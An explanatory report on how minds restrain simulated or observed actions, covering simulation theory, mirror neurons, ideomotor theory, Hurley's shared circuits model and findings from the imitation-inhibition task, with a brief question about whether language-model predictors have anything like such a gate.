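# How minds keep simulated actions from being carried out, and whether predictors do anything similar

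## What does it mean to simulate someone else's action, and why might it need stopping?

In psychology and the philosophy of mind, to simulate an action, whether one's own or someone else's, is to represent it using some of the processes that would produce it. Researchers use this idea to explain how people understand and predict one another. But if understanding an action uses some of the same processes as doing it, why do people so rarely end up doing it?

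When a woman watches a friend reach for a cup of coffee, she knows at once that he wants to drink. On one influential view, she knows this partly because her own brain has begun, in a small way, to prepare the same reach. If so, her brain contains a shared representation, an internal state that occurs both when she reaches and when she sees someone else reach. The best-known candidates are mirror neurons, nerve cells whose firing changes both when an animal acts and when it watches a similar action. Neuroscientists found them in macaque monkeys, in a region of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare movements. A typical cell fires when the monkey grasps a piece of food and again when it sees an experimenter grasp one. Yet the woman's hand stays where it is. In this report, a gate is whatever keeps a represented action from becoming a movement. It could be a brain process that actively suppresses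 the reach, or a way of coding the friend's reach that never connects to her arm muscles.

### Deciding without acting

The view that people understand others in this way is called simulation theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), it took its modern form in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published separate articles defending it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its fullest statement in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank wants a beer and believes he can buy one at the Central Café. His decision-making works from that desire and belief, and he goes in. Someone predicting Frank can imagine having the same desire and belief, and use her own decision-making to reach an imagined decision to go in. She then expects Frank to go in, but does not go in herself.

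Simulation theorists say that she has taken her decision-making "off-line", meaning that it runs while disconnected from action. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the system goes off-line first, "so that the output is not actual behavior". The definition therefore already includes the fact that the decision isn't carried out, but it doesn't explain how the brain prevents the action.

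Whether a simulated action needs stopping depends partly on what counts as simulation, which philosophers dispute. Goldman defined a simulated state as one that resembles the real state and has that resemblance as part of its function. Susan Hurley objected that a sufficiently clever reasoner could work out from facts about eyesight what a banana looks like, and so produce something resembling the sight of one, without re-enacting anything. She thought the mark of simulation was reuse, in which a mechanism with one main job also does a second. If people do reuse their ordinary decision-making to predict others, then that process is linked to action and something has to break the link. Heal suggested that the mind might instead have two decision mechanisms that follow the same logic, one fed by real beliefs and desires and the other by imagined ones. The second would have no link to action,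 so nothing would need to go off-line. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answered that two mechanisms would take more resources than one, and that imagined reasoning mixes freely with real belief. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and who really believes that people in France speak French, will conclude within the imagining that Romans speak French. That would be hard to explain if the two mechanisms were sealed off from each other.

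Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that a person's planning system runs forwards to produce her own actions and, at the same time, in reverse to find the goals behind other people's. Otherwise she would have to stop whatever she was doing to make sense of anyone else. As a sign of this double use he cites motor contagion, in which seeing one movement disturbs the making of another. If he is right, "off-line" cannot mean disconnecting the whole system, because whatever blocks her friend's plan must let her own through at the same time. Gordon thinks people mostly don't need to keep track of whose beliefs are whose, since "there is a puddle in the path" helps predict anyone's actions, including one's own. They do need to keep track of whose intentions and motor plans are whose.

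### Adding inhibition to the theory

Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese were the first to connect simulation theory with mirror neurons, in 1998. They reasoned that when a monkey grasps something, the firing of these cells amounts to a plan to grasp. When the monkey only watches, the same firing still amounts to that plan, but the observer tags it as belonging to the other animal, and so works backwards from a movement to the plan behind it. They added that the observer's plan is largely inhibited. As evidence that humans do something similar, they cited an experiment in which people's hand muscles responded more strongly to magnetic stimulation of the brain while they watched someone grasp an object, and patients with prefrontal damage who compulsively copy an examiner's gestures. The muscle responses suggest that the inhibition is slightly incomplete, and the patients' copying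 suggests that it can fail.

Gallese and Goldman called mirror neurons a primitive version of simulation, or perhaps only a precursor. They also noted that nobody had seen monkeys imitate in association with mirror-neuron activity, and that they knew of no clear evidence that adult macaques imitate grasping at all. Perhaps monkeys inhibit the movement very effectively, or perhaps the activity never pushed towards movement, so there was nothing to inhibit.

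Hurley (2008), in *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, made the gate an explicit part of the theory. She built her model in layers, starting with feedback control of the kind a thermostat performs when it repeatedly compares the room with a target and adjusts the heat. Feedback is slow, so she added prediction. A copy of each motor command evokes the sensations that usually follow, and the system can correct an overshoot before it happens. In the next layer, the same associations also run in reverse. If reaching has always gone together with the sight of a hand closing on a cup, then that sight will evoke the command for reaching, no matter whose hand it is. Hurley called this mirroring, and if it is strong enough and nothing inhibits it, the result is copying. She then added monitored inhibition, in which the system stops the motor output, keeps the associations active, and keeps track of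 having stopped the output. A last layer supplies imaginary inputs, so that a person can work through what others might do as well as what they are doing.

Mirroring alone indicates that a reach is under way, but not who is reaching. In Hurley's model, the brain gets that information by monitoring whether the mirrored action's output is inhibited. If it is, the action counts as someone else's, and if it isn't, the action counts as one's own. Monitoring inhibition also separates what a person is doing from what she might do, since the predicted result of an inhibited action is the result of a merely possible one. In this model, the inhibition comes before the brain works out whose action it is, the reverse of what most people would suppose, which makes it harder to see what would trigger the inhibition.

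She offered the model as an account of how such abilities could arise, not of how the brain in fact produces them. Some of its predictions were safe, such as that patients can lose inhibition and keep copying, which was known from the 1980s. A riskier suggestion was that people who have trouble weighing up their own options should also have trouble understanding other people's actions, because both draw on the same inhibition. *Does one size fit all?* (2008), a commentary published alongside the article, objected that control theory suits action but that there is no evidence it suits pain, touch or disgust, where mirroring also occurs.

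### The argument for a gate

Put in order, the reasoning that leads from simulation to a gate runs like this:

1. Seeing or imagining an action engages some of the machinery for performing it.
2. That machinery, once engaged, tends to produce the action.
3. People seldom perform the actions they see or imagine.
4. So something holds those actions back.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical, and step 4 is an inference from them. The muscle experiment supports the claim that watching an action engages some of the machinery for doing it, although "some of the machinery" could mean a great deal or very little. We know from daily life that people seldom act out what they see, but there are small exceptions. Hurley describes an experiment in which people working beside a partner who rubbed her foot began to rub their own feet more, then began touching their faces when a new partner did that.

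The argument that simulated actions need stopping rests mostly on the claim that the motor machinery, once engaged, tends to produce action. This claim comes from ideomotor theory, William James's idea that every representation of a movement awakens that movement to some degree. Hurley cites an experiment that Eidelberg published in 1929. He told people to point to their nose when they heard "Nose!" and to a lamp when they heard "Lamp". They made no mistakes while he made the right gesture along with them, but they tended to copy him when he did something else. This is good evidence that a seen movement can compete with an intended one, but weaker evidence that a seen movement prompts action by itself, because these people were already prepared to point. Hurley went further and called copying a default that adults have to override. She relied partly on experiments in which thinking about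 professors improved people's scores in a general knowledge test and thinking about the elderly slowed their walking, but other laboratories have mostly failed to repeat those results.

Whether the brain needs an active way to stop simulated actions also depends on how strong that tendency is. It would need one if seeing someone reach regularly came close to setting off a real reach. If the push nearly always faded well short of movement, it would be "held back" only in the weak sense that it was not strong enough to cause movement.

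### Three accounts of the restraint

On the self-other account, a dedicated process restrains simulated actions by distinguishing a person's own representations from those caused by other people. Sowden and Shah (2014) argue in *Self-other control* that a person resists copying a hand movement by strengthening her own plan and damping the other person's, and that she does the reverse to see things from someone else's point of view. They propose that one mechanism switches between the two, mainly in the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. If so, damage there should make people worse at both resisting imitation and taking another's perspective, but leave them able to handle conflicts that involve nobody else. Interference from a moving hand should also differ in kind from interference from, say, an arrow pointing the wrong way, and training in one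 social skill should improve another. Sowden and Shah report one experiment in which practice at inhibiting imitation improved people's perspective-taking.

The general-control account needs no dedicated process. A moving hand is a distraction like any other, and people deal with it the way they settle any conflict between responses. Damage to the multiple-demand network, the frontal and parietal regions active in many kinds of difficult task, should then make people copy more and also fall into other unwanted habits, such as picking up and using whatever is in reach. Hurley recognized this possibility and left open whether one kind of inhibition controls both. The moving hand and the misleading arrow should also interfere in much the same way. Practice with any sort of conflict should help people resist imitation, and practice at resisting imitation should improve perspective-taking no more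 than other conflict practice does. Sowden and Shah discuss a related idea, that the TPJ and medial prefrontal cortex separate what is relevant to the task from what is not, whether it concerns oneself or someone else. They thought it unclear how this could extend to the range of social abilities they were interested in.

The separation account holds that the brain codes simulated actions in a way that does not drive the muscles, so little or nothing needs suppressing. Heal's two decision mechanisms are a similar idea in philosophy, though separation does not require two mechanisms, since the same cells could take part in both simulation and action in different patterns. If so, damage to control regions alone should release little copying, while damage that blurred the two codes should release a lot. Interference should be small and appear mainly when the seen movement matches something the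 person is already prepared to do. Practice at holding back should change little, because there is little to hold back, but experience that alters how sight and movement are linked should matter. A brain could also combine these arrangements, keeping most simulated action apart by its coding and suppressing the rest.

All three accounts assume that people simulate one another, but the main rival to simulation theory denies that they need to. Theory theorists hold that people predict one another from general knowledge, most of it unspoken. Someone who knows that people who want a beer tend to go where they believe it is sold can predict what Frank will do without making a decision in his place, so there is no simulated action to stop. Shaun Nichols, with Stich, Leslie and Klein, asked whether predictions of behaviour are "cognitively penetrable", meaning that the predictor's beliefs about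 how people behave can change the predictions. If people predict by running their own decision-making, those beliefs should make no difference, so errors caused by them are evidence that people use a theory. Gordon replies that a brain that already has a planning system would waste resources by storing a model of one as well. He also points out that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who favour the theory-based view, allow that simulation would fit their data equally well.

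The dispute is still open, but the puzzle about restraint does not depend on how it is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims, that mental simulation happens and that it plays a central part in understanding other minds. A gate is worth looking for as long as the first is true. The woman watching her friend might work out what he wants entirely by theory, and her arm might still be slightly readier to reach.

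A similar question arises for predictors, systems trained to estimate what comes next in data, such as a language model before any further training. To continue an angry man's words, a predictor must in some way represent what he would say, and its output is those words. It is unclear whether such a system has anything like a gate, or whether a system that only predicts has anything to hold back.

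## Why would seeing an action make a person ready to do it?

If watching her friend reach makes the woman's arm readier to reach, something must connect the sight of his arm with the muscles of hers. Ideomotor theory, the oldest detailed account of that connection, began as an attempt to explain how people control their own movements. The woman can pick up a cup without knowing which muscles she uses or in what order, but she knows how picking up a cup looks and feels.

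William James argued in 1890 that the idea of a movement's sensations is enough to bring the movement about, in simple cases without any further act of will. He wrote that he would notice dust on his sleeve during a conversation and brush it off without deciding to. He claimed that every such idea awakens its movement to some degree, but that it has its full effect only when no contrary idea is present. Someone who imagines crooking her finger while holding it straight will feel it tingle, but it stays still because she is also thinking of keeping it still. James explained lying in bed on a freezing morning in the same way. The thought of the cold keeps the thought of getting up from taking effect until the person forgets the cold for a moment and finds that she has got up.

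So James's theory held from the start that another thought could stop a person from carrying out an imagined movement, whatever had put the movement in their mind. His evidence was mostly his own experience, though, and he did not explain how the idea of a movement comes to activate the right muscles.

### How people learn what their movements do

Behaviourists saw no need for ideas as causes of behaviour, and ideomotor theory was neglected until the psychologist Anthony Greenwald revived it in 1970. Marcel Brass tells this history in a chapter of Genschow and Cracco's *Automatic Imitation* (2025). In Greenwald's version, a baby moves her hand and sees it move. After many repetitions, the motor command and the sight become associated, so that giving the command calls up the expected sight and thinking of the sight calls up the command. She can then move her hand by thinking of the result.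 Another person's hand looks much like her own, so seeing it move also calls up the command to move hers.

If hearing herself cry makes a baby cry, she should never stop. Greenwald's answer to this objection was that the anticipated image of the result drives the movement, not the result itself. To stop, the baby needs only to tell the imagined sound from the real one.

In *Effect anticipation and action control*, Elsner and Hommel (2001) tested the learning step with effects that nobody could be born expecting. In their experiments, people pressed a left or a right key, and one key always produced a low tone and the other a high one. Later, people heard a tone first and had to press a key in response. Both their speed and their choice of key depended on which key had earlier produced that tone.

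Four German laboratories repeated one of these experiments with 120 people, and Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*. After 200 practice presses, people heard one of the tones and freely chose either key. On half the trials a bell meant they should not press, which discouraged them from choosing in advance. They picked the key that had produced the tone 57.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The effect was about half as large as in the original study. Seven people made the matching choice more than 90% of the time, which looks more like a deliberate rule than an influence of the tone. When the researchers left out people with such extreme scores, the figure fell to 54.7%, so the learned link seems real but its effect on choice is weak.

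The same project also tested whether people anticipate the effects of their actions. Pressing a key lit up a square on the screen, in either the corresponding position or one two places away. People were 15 ms slower to press when the square was going to appear two places away, even though it appeared only after the press. Something about the effect must therefore have influenced them while they were preparing to press.

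*Influence of Action-Effect Associations Acquired by Ideomotor Learning on Imitation* (Bunlon, Marshall and colleagues, 2015) tested copying, using finger movements rather than tones and squares. Students lifted their index or little finger 400 times, choosing which one each time, while a cover hid their hand. Each time, a hand on a screen immediately lifted a finger, which was the same finger for one group and the opposite one for the other. The students then had to copy finger movements as fast as they could, and those who had seen matching fingers did better. The result held in a second experiment, which turned the hand on the screen sideways so that people could not simply match left with left.

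### Shared codes for seeing and doing

Most psychologists had treated perception and action as separate stages, with a translation step between them. Wolfgang Prinz proposed in the 1990s that they use a common code, so no translation is necessary. Bernhard Hommel, Prinz and their colleagues developed this idea into the Theory of Event Coding in 2001. In this theory, the mind represents both seen events and planned actions as bundles of features, such as "left", "index finger" or "upwards", which they called event files. A seen event and a planned action can share features because the features describe things in the world, such as where a finger goes, rather than what happens in the eye or the muscle.

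Suppose a person has to lift her index finger when the number 1 appears and her middle finger when the number 2 appears, while ignoring a hand on the screen. If the number 1 appears and the hand lifts its index finger, the sight activates "index finger" and "lift", the features of the plan she needs, so that plan is already partly prepared. If the hand lifts its middle finger instead, the sight activates "middle finger" and "lift", features of the other plan, which she has to keep ready because half the trials call for it. The two plans then compete, so she responds more slowly and sometimes lifts the wrong finger. Psychologists call this pattern automatic imitation. The standard way to measure it is the imitation-inhibition task, which is essentially the set-up described here.

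This explanation doesn't require the hand to belong to somebody else. An arrow pointing at one of her fingers would also share features with one of the two plans, though fewer than the hand does. The Theory of Event Coding therefore fits most easily with the general-control account, which holds that people resist copying in the same way they deal with any distraction.

Overlap can also make seeing harder. Once a plan has bound a feature into its bundle, the feature is less available for anything else. In another of the experiments that Janczyk and colleagues repeated, people prepared a left or right key press, held it ready, and then briefly saw an arrow. They identified the arrow correctly 57% of the time when it pointed the same way as the planned press and 63% when it pointed the other way. This effect was about a quarter of its original size, and its margin of error just reaches zero.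 In the theory, overlap can help when a feature is only active and hinder when it is already bound, so the theory can fit many results after the fact. A later revision, *Theory of Event Coding (TEC) V2.0*, adds control processes and considers how much a person's current goals affect how these bundles are formed and retrieved.

### Where the match comes from

A common code makes copying easy, but a person has to acquire it first. An observer sees the outside of another person's movement but not the muscle activity that produced it, so she has to find the command that would produce the same movement in her own body. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, and the philosopher Johann Tetens described it as early as the eighteenth century. It is hardest for faces, because she can compare another person's hand with her own but can't see her own face.

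One answer is that people are born with links between seeing actions and doing them. James thought of imitation as an instinct, although Alexander Bain had objected in 1855 that this would require endless inborn links, one for each thing a person can copy. The idea returned in 1977, when Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy facial gestures. Meltzoff later proposed that infants are born with a simple scheme of the body, onto which they can map both the tongue they see and the tongue they feel. Other researchers have disputed the newborn finding, which is the strongest support for his model. Some scientists argue that mirror neurons are an evolved adaptation for matching seen actions to one's own. Brass points out in Genschow and Cracco that the existence of these cells can't settle whether the links are inborn, because theories in which people learn them also predict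 such cells. A middle position is that genes supply only a bias towards learning matching links.

Cecilia Heyes's theory of associative sequence learning explains this readiness without any special mechanism. Whenever a sight and a movement reliably occur together, the mind links them, just as it would link any two events. People form mostly the same links because they have mostly the same experiences. Everyone sees their own hands as they use them, but to link the sight of a facial expression with the movement that makes it, they need mirrors or other people, such as parents who copy their baby's expressions or fellow spectators who wince at the same moment. People copy a new dance by combining steps they have already linked, in the order they see them.

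Ideomotor theorists agree with Heyes that people learn to match the actions they see with their own movements, but they explain the link differently. Greenwald and Brass think it comes from a lifetime of controlling one's own movements, and that an anticipated image connects the sight of an action to the motor command. Heyes thinks it is an ordinary association in which one's own actions have no special role, so different experience should be able to change it.

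### Training people to do the opposite

Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, tried to reverse the link between seeing an action and being ready to do it. They applied a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the hand and measured the twitch in two muscles, one that moves the index finger outwards and one that moves the little finger outwards. Before training, each muscle twitched more while people watched the finger it controls move than while they watched the other finger move. Half of the 16 participants then spent 864 trials moving the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. The other half moved the same finger they saw move.

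A day later, the first group's pattern had reversed, so that watching an index finger move now favoured the little-finger muscle. The second group's pattern had not changed. Both groups had seen and made the same movements equally often, and only the pairing was different, so the pairing must have caused the reversal. The study was small, and Catmur and colleagues had chosen the participants from 44 people because they showed the clearest initial effect. That would tend to make the effect shrink on a second measurement, but would not reverse it in only one group.

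Training can even produce such responses to things that are not bodies. In *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012) had people practise pairing shapes with hand actions, and afterwards found mirror-like brain responses to the shapes.

Ideomotor theorists reply that people can learn a new rule in a few trials, and that a fresh rule such as "little finger means index finger" might temporarily outweigh the old link without changing it. Brass suggested that timing could show whether the old link had been outweighed or changed. In *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 80 people. A hand on a screen curled or straightened its fingers, and a colour indicated which of the two movements participants should make. The colour appeared at various moments before,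 during or after the hand's movement. The later it appeared, the longer the sight of the movement had to influence the participant's own hand. One group then spent 720 trials doing the opposite of what they saw, and everyone repeated the original task the next day. The table gives that group's automatic imitation, which is how much slower they were when the seen movement conflicted with the required one than when it matched.

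| Colour appeared after the seen movement by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 23 ms | 21 ms |
| 100 ms | 47 ms | 31 ms |
| 200 ms | 47 ms | 23 ms |
| 300 ms | 39 ms | 21 ms |
| 400 ms | 34 ms | 17 ms |

Counter-training cut the effect by a third to a half at every delay except zero, where the effect barely changed, and did not eliminate it at any delay. The other group practised copying what they saw, and their results did not change. Earlier studies with magnetic pulses had disagreed about when counter-training changes muscle responses. Guido Barchiesi and Luigi Cattaneo found in 2013 that it altered only the later responses, while Andrea Cavallo and colleagues found in 2014 that it altered them at every moment when a response occurred.

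Genovese and colleagues think two processes are probably at work. A fast, rigid one pushes people towards copying, and a slower one applies whatever rule they have recently learned. The researchers also consider that training may instead teach people to suppress copying, so that people who see fingers curl learn not to curl their own, and that this suppression takes time to build up. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and they suspect that people learned both a new rule and some suppression.

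The result at zero delay is weaker evidence for a rigid process than it looks. The effect there was small to start with, and people varied enough that practice could have reduced it by up to about 11 ms. It could therefore have fallen by a third, as it did at 100 ms. Genovese and colleagues also concede that a link built up over a lifetime should survive 40 minutes of contrary practice, so a fast process that resists brief training could still have been learned in childhood.

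### Is copying special enough to need its own gate?

If people learn these links, copying is one of many learned responses. A driver learns to press the brake when the car ahead slows down. When she is a passenger and sees the same thing, her foot may twitch, but she mostly keeps it still. Presumably she has no brain process specifically for not braking. Whatever keeps her foot still might also keep her arm still when her friend reaches for his coffee. If so, the argument that simulation requires a gate gives no reason to expect one specifically for imitation.

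This weakens the case for the self-other account but doesn't refute it. Matching links may be stronger than most others simply because people have practiced them so much, and a strong habit may need more restraint than a weak one. People could also learn the restraint itself, as the second reading of the 2026 experiment implies. That restraint would be specific to particular seen movements but would not depend on an inborn mechanism for telling self from other.

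In Genschow and Cracco, Brass draws a different conclusion from ideomotor theory, that people need some way of telling their own intentions from the movements they see, however they came to link seeing an action with doing it. He starts from Hurley's point that mirroring alone doesn't show whose reach it is. A red brake light doesn't raise that problem, because it looks nothing like a foot pressing a pedal and nobody could mistake it for her own intention.

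## How strongly does watching one movement interfere with making another?

The imitation-inhibition task measures how strongly seeing a movement pushes people towards making it. Marcel Brass and his colleagues published it in 2000, and psychologists have since used it more than any other test of the tendency to copy.

### One trial, step by step

Genschow, van Den Bossche and colleagues (2017), in *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated*, gave a typical version of the task to 196 students in Belgium. To start each trial, the student held down two keys with her right index and middle fingers. A cross appeared for half a second, followed by a picture of a left hand at rest for a fifth of a second. In the next picture, the hand had lifted its index finger, its middle finger or neither, and the number 1 or 2 appeared between the two fingers. The number indicated which finger the student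 had to lift as fast as she could.

A trial is congruent when the hand lifts the finger that the number signals, incongruent when it lifts the other finger, and neutral when it doesn't move. Each student did 120 trials of each kind.

| Trial | Average response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 426 ms | 2.7% |
| Neutral | 451 ms | 3.3% |
| Incongruent | 473 ms | 7.1% |

The students were 46 ms faster on congruent than on incongruent trials, about a tenth of their response time. Compared with neutral trials, they responded 25 ms faster when the hand made a matching movement and 21 ms slower when it made a conflicting one. They also made about twice as many errors when the hand lifted the other finger as when it stayed still.

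The total effect is more certain than how it divides into help and hindrance. Divyush Khemka and Caroline Catmur point out in Genschow and Cracco that any sudden change on the screen makes people more alert. A moving hand could therefore speed up responses on both congruent and incongruent trials, while a still hand would not. If so, using the still hand as the neutral baseline makes the help look larger than it is and the hindrance smaller. Some experimenters have replaced the still hand with one that briefly shrinks or breaks up into pixels, but the alerting effect depends on how much the picture changes, so a perfect baseline may not exist.

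### What changes the effect

In *Automatic imitation: a meta-analysis*, Cracco, Bardi and colleagues (2018) pooled 226 experiments from 161 studies. The average effect was 0.95 standard deviations of people's scores (margin of error 0.88 to 1.02), which is large by the usual standards of psychology. If the scores followed a bell curve, about five people in six would be slower on incongruent trials than on congruent ones.

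Seeing the same finger they had to move helped people respond, and so did seeing the same kind of movement. The effect was larger when people had to choose between two responses than when they knew in advance which one to make. But even when a person has to open her hand on every trial, and the signal is the sight of another hand opening or closing, she responds faster if that hand opens. Competition between two prepared plans, which the Theory of Event Coding uses to explain the effect, therefore can't fully explain it.

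Cracco and colleagues also found a larger effect for human than for nonhuman agents, and for movements without a goal than for movements with one. People's beliefs about whether the agent was alive, the speed pattern of the movement and the viewing angle made no difference. They found no evidence that the effect was related to empathy or autism. They concluded that their results challenge the view that a person's tendency to imitate is a sign of how well she functions socially.

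Watching a hand can interfere with movement even if the hand doesn't look human. Westfal, Cracco and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of an online imitation-inhibition task*, compared a human-looking hand with a robot's hand in 104 people who did the task on their own computers. The interference was 45 ms for the human hand and 34 ms for the robot's, or about three-quarters as much. Since a robot is hardly another person, it is odd that so much interference remains if people resist copying by telling their own intentions from someone else's.

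Interference can also change the form of a movement. In a 2003 experiment by James Kilner and colleagues, people swung one arm from side to side or up and down while watching someone else swing an arm in the same direction or the other one. Their swings became less regular when the directions differed. Watching a robot arm had no such effect, and the same group later traced the difference to the way human arms slow down at the end of each swing. Khemka and Catmur add that the human model performed live and was probably less regular than the robot, which may have contributed to the original result.

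### Copying the finger or following the side

Part of the effect in the finger task comes from the position of the moving finger rather than from imitation. The hand on the screen is usually a left hand that mirrors the participant's right hand, so the index finger is on the left side of both. When the hand lifts its index finger and the number is her cue to lift hers, she sees movement on the left and has to respond with the finger on the left. People respond faster on the side where something has just appeared, even if it isn't a hand. Psychologists call this spatial compatibility, and Bertenthal, Longo and Kosobud (2006), in *Imitative Response Tendencies Following Observation of Intransitive Actions*, pointed out that researchers had been mixing it up with imitation.

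Catmur and Heyes separated the two in 2011 by showing both left and right hands. On a right hand that faces the participant, the index finger is on her right, so it is on the opposite side from her own right index finger. The times below are invented to show how the calculation works. In every row, the number is her cue to lift her right index finger.

| Hand on screen | Finger it lifts | Same finger as hers? | Same side as hers? | Invented time |
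|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Index | Yes | Yes | 450 ms |
| Right | Index | Yes | No | 480 ms |
| Right | Middle | No | Yes | 465 ms |
| Left | Middle | No | No | 500 ms |

Trials with the same finger average 465 ms (450 and 480) and trials with a different finger average 482.5 ms (465 and 500), so the imitative effect is 17.5 ms. Trials on the same side average 457.5 ms (450 and 465) and trials on the other side average 490 ms (480 and 500), so the spatial effect is 32.5 ms. Together they make 50 ms, the gap between the first row and the last. An experimenter who showed only left hands would have had only those two rows, and would have attributed the whole 50 ms to imitation.

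Real results are similar. When Westfal and colleagues showed 93 people both left and right hands, the imitative effect was 14 ms and the spatial effect 34 ms, and neither changed the other. In two similar experiments with only left hands, the combined effect was 51 and 60 ms. In *What are reaction time indices of automatic imitation measuring?*, Ramsey (2018) reviewed earlier experiments that separated the two effects and estimated that the imitative effect was a quarter to a third the size of the spatial one.

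The 14 ms average is also small compared with how much people differ. If the scores in that experiment followed a bell curve, the published statistics imply that roughly a third of participants were slightly faster when the hand they watched lifted a different finger from theirs. Some of that variation would be noise, since each person did only 50 trials of each kind.

Many experimenters have tried another remedy, turning the hand on the screen by 90 degrees so that its fingers lie one above the other. This works less well than they hoped, because people who respond with the right hand tend to link "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". Czekóová, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation or Polarity Correspondence?*, tested 293 people with hands turned in either direction. A left hand turned anticlockwise produced an effect of 40 ms, and a right hand turned the same way produced 10 ms.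 When the hands were turned clockwise, the left produced almost no effect and the right reversed it, so people were 8 ms slower when the fingers matched.

The link between "up" and "right" explains the large gap between the two anticlockwise hands. It doesn't explain the results for the clockwise hands, where Czekóová and colleagues had expected a slightly larger effect for the right hand than for the left. Genschow and colleagues had also set the students' hands at a right angle to the hand on the screen, so imitation probably doesn't account for all of their 46 ms effect either.

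### Do people differ reliably?

Researchers have often used the task to compare people, such as by asking whether those with more empathy copy more. These comparisons require each person's score to be stable. Genschow and colleagues calculated each student's effect separately from the odd and the even trials, and the two agreed well, at 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Westfal and colleagues got 0.81, both in the laboratory and online.

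A score can be consistent within one session without describing anything lasting about the person. *Are we capturing individual differences?* (Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues, 2025) tested 150 students twice, two to three weeks apart. Agreement between the sessions ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 across versions of the task, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. This may be partly because the students did only 24 trials of each kind, compared with 120 in the 2017 experiment. But a task that affects nearly everyone in a similar way is often bad at ranking people, because the differences between them are small compared with the noise.

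These results weaken the evidence that copying is unrelated to empathy. An unstable score can't correlate strongly with anything, so the task could fail to detect a real connection. The instability is also a reason to doubt small studies that did find one. Genschow and colleagues tested many personality scales, and after they corrected for the number of tests, only one correlation remained significant, between the effect and how distressed people say they become in tense situations.

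Pennington and colleagues also found that the effect shrank from 27 ms with a left hand to about 5 ms with a right hand, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They took the right-hand version to be free of spatial influence. If Czekóová and colleagues are right, however, the link between "up" and "right" works against imitation when a right hand is turned this way, so the 5 ms may be what remains after two opposite effects nearly cancel.

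### Copying in conversation

In everyday life, people copy one another outright. Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh reported in 1999 that people do this without meaning to, and named it the chameleon effect. Much as in the experiment Hurley describes, people touched their faces more beside a partner who kept touching hers, and shook their feet more beside one who kept shaking hers. Both partners secretly worked for the experimenters. Comparing two movements helps rule out the possibility that a fidgety partner simply makes people fidget more in general. People in such experiments usually say afterwards that they didn't notice the partner's habit or their own copying.

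Genschow and colleagues had their students do a version of this as well as the finger task. Each student watched two ten-minute videos of a woman reading children's stories. She touched her nose every 20 seconds in one and her hair every 20 seconds in the other, while a webcam recorded the student. The students copied her, so the basic result held up in a larger sample, but the effect was small. While watching about 30 touches of one kind, the average student made 1.2 more touches of that kind than while watching the other video.

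Students with a large effect in the finger task mimicked no more than the others, and in a Bayesian analysis of the response times, the absence of a positive correlation was at least 25 times as likely as its presence. This would be strong evidence that the tasks measure different things if the mimicry scores had reliably measured differences between people. But when Genschow and colleagues compared scores from the odd and even minutes of the videos, they found no agreement. Ramsey therefore concluded that there is no robust evidence for or against treating the finger task as a laboratory version of everyday copying.

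Social cues might provide a better test, since they should affect both kinds of copying if the two share a cause. Some early experiments found a larger effect in the finger task when the person on the screen looked straight at the participant. Trilla, Wnendt and Dziobek (2020), in *Conditional effects of gaze on automatic imitation*, tested this in 60 people, using both hands to separate imitation from the effect of location, and found no overall influence of gaze on either. Lauren Marsh and colleagues had also separated the two in an earlier experiment, and found that gaze influenced only the spatial effect.

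Yawning is the clearest case in which seeing an act leads to doing it. In an experiment by Steven Platek and colleagues in 2003, 41.5% of people yawned at least once while watching videos of people yawning, compared with 9% for other videos, which included people laughing. People can also catch a yawn by hearing one or thinking about one. They can even copy an act they only anticipate. Genschow and Brass reported in 2015 that people who watched someone wrinkle her nose were more likely to scratch their own, although she never scratched hers. Ideomotor theory predicts this, because it holds that the idea of scratching is enough to prompt it.

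### How close do people come to copying?

Interference in the finger task seems to depend on which movements people are preparing to make. In *Automatically Controlled*, Hemed, Mark-Tavger and colleagues showed people highly familiar movements that were similar to the ones the task required but were never required themselves. People generally didn't imitate them, as the separation account predicts. But Hemed and colleagues started from the idea that control can operate without intention, so their result is also compatible with a gate that blocks every movement the person isn't preparing to make.

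The mimicry experiments make it harder to say that preparation is always necessary. People listening to a story about a rabbit weren't preparing to touch their noses, yet they did so slightly more often. Perhaps an influence too weak to have an effect in half a second can still have one over ten minutes, when people have nothing else to do with their hands and might well have touched their faces anyway.

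Cracco and Brass replied to Ramsey in 2019 and defended the task as a measure of imitation. There is good evidence that location doesn't explain the whole effect, because the matching finger still helps when experimenters show both hands, and human hands have more effect than robot hands. The effect also doesn't depend on one laboratory's equipment, since scores were about as large and as consistent when people did the task online at home. But these results don't show whether the process that slows a finger also leads people to copy each other in conversation, which was Ramsey's main question. Genschow and colleagues suggest that the finger task and the mimicry task capture different aspects of imitation. They may be right, but this will be hard to test until someone finds a more reliable way to measure mimicry.

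The harder problem in testing for a gate is that response times reflect both how strongly the seen movement prompts imitation and how well the person resists. Khemka and Catmur point out that a small effect could come from a weak tendency to imitate or from a strong one that the person suppresses. Congruent trials are a better guide to the strength of that tendency because there is nothing to suppress. Responses on these trials are about 25 ms faster, though some of that comes from location and alertness. Even this measure is imperfect, because someone who suppressed their response to all of the hand's movements would also lose some of the benefit.

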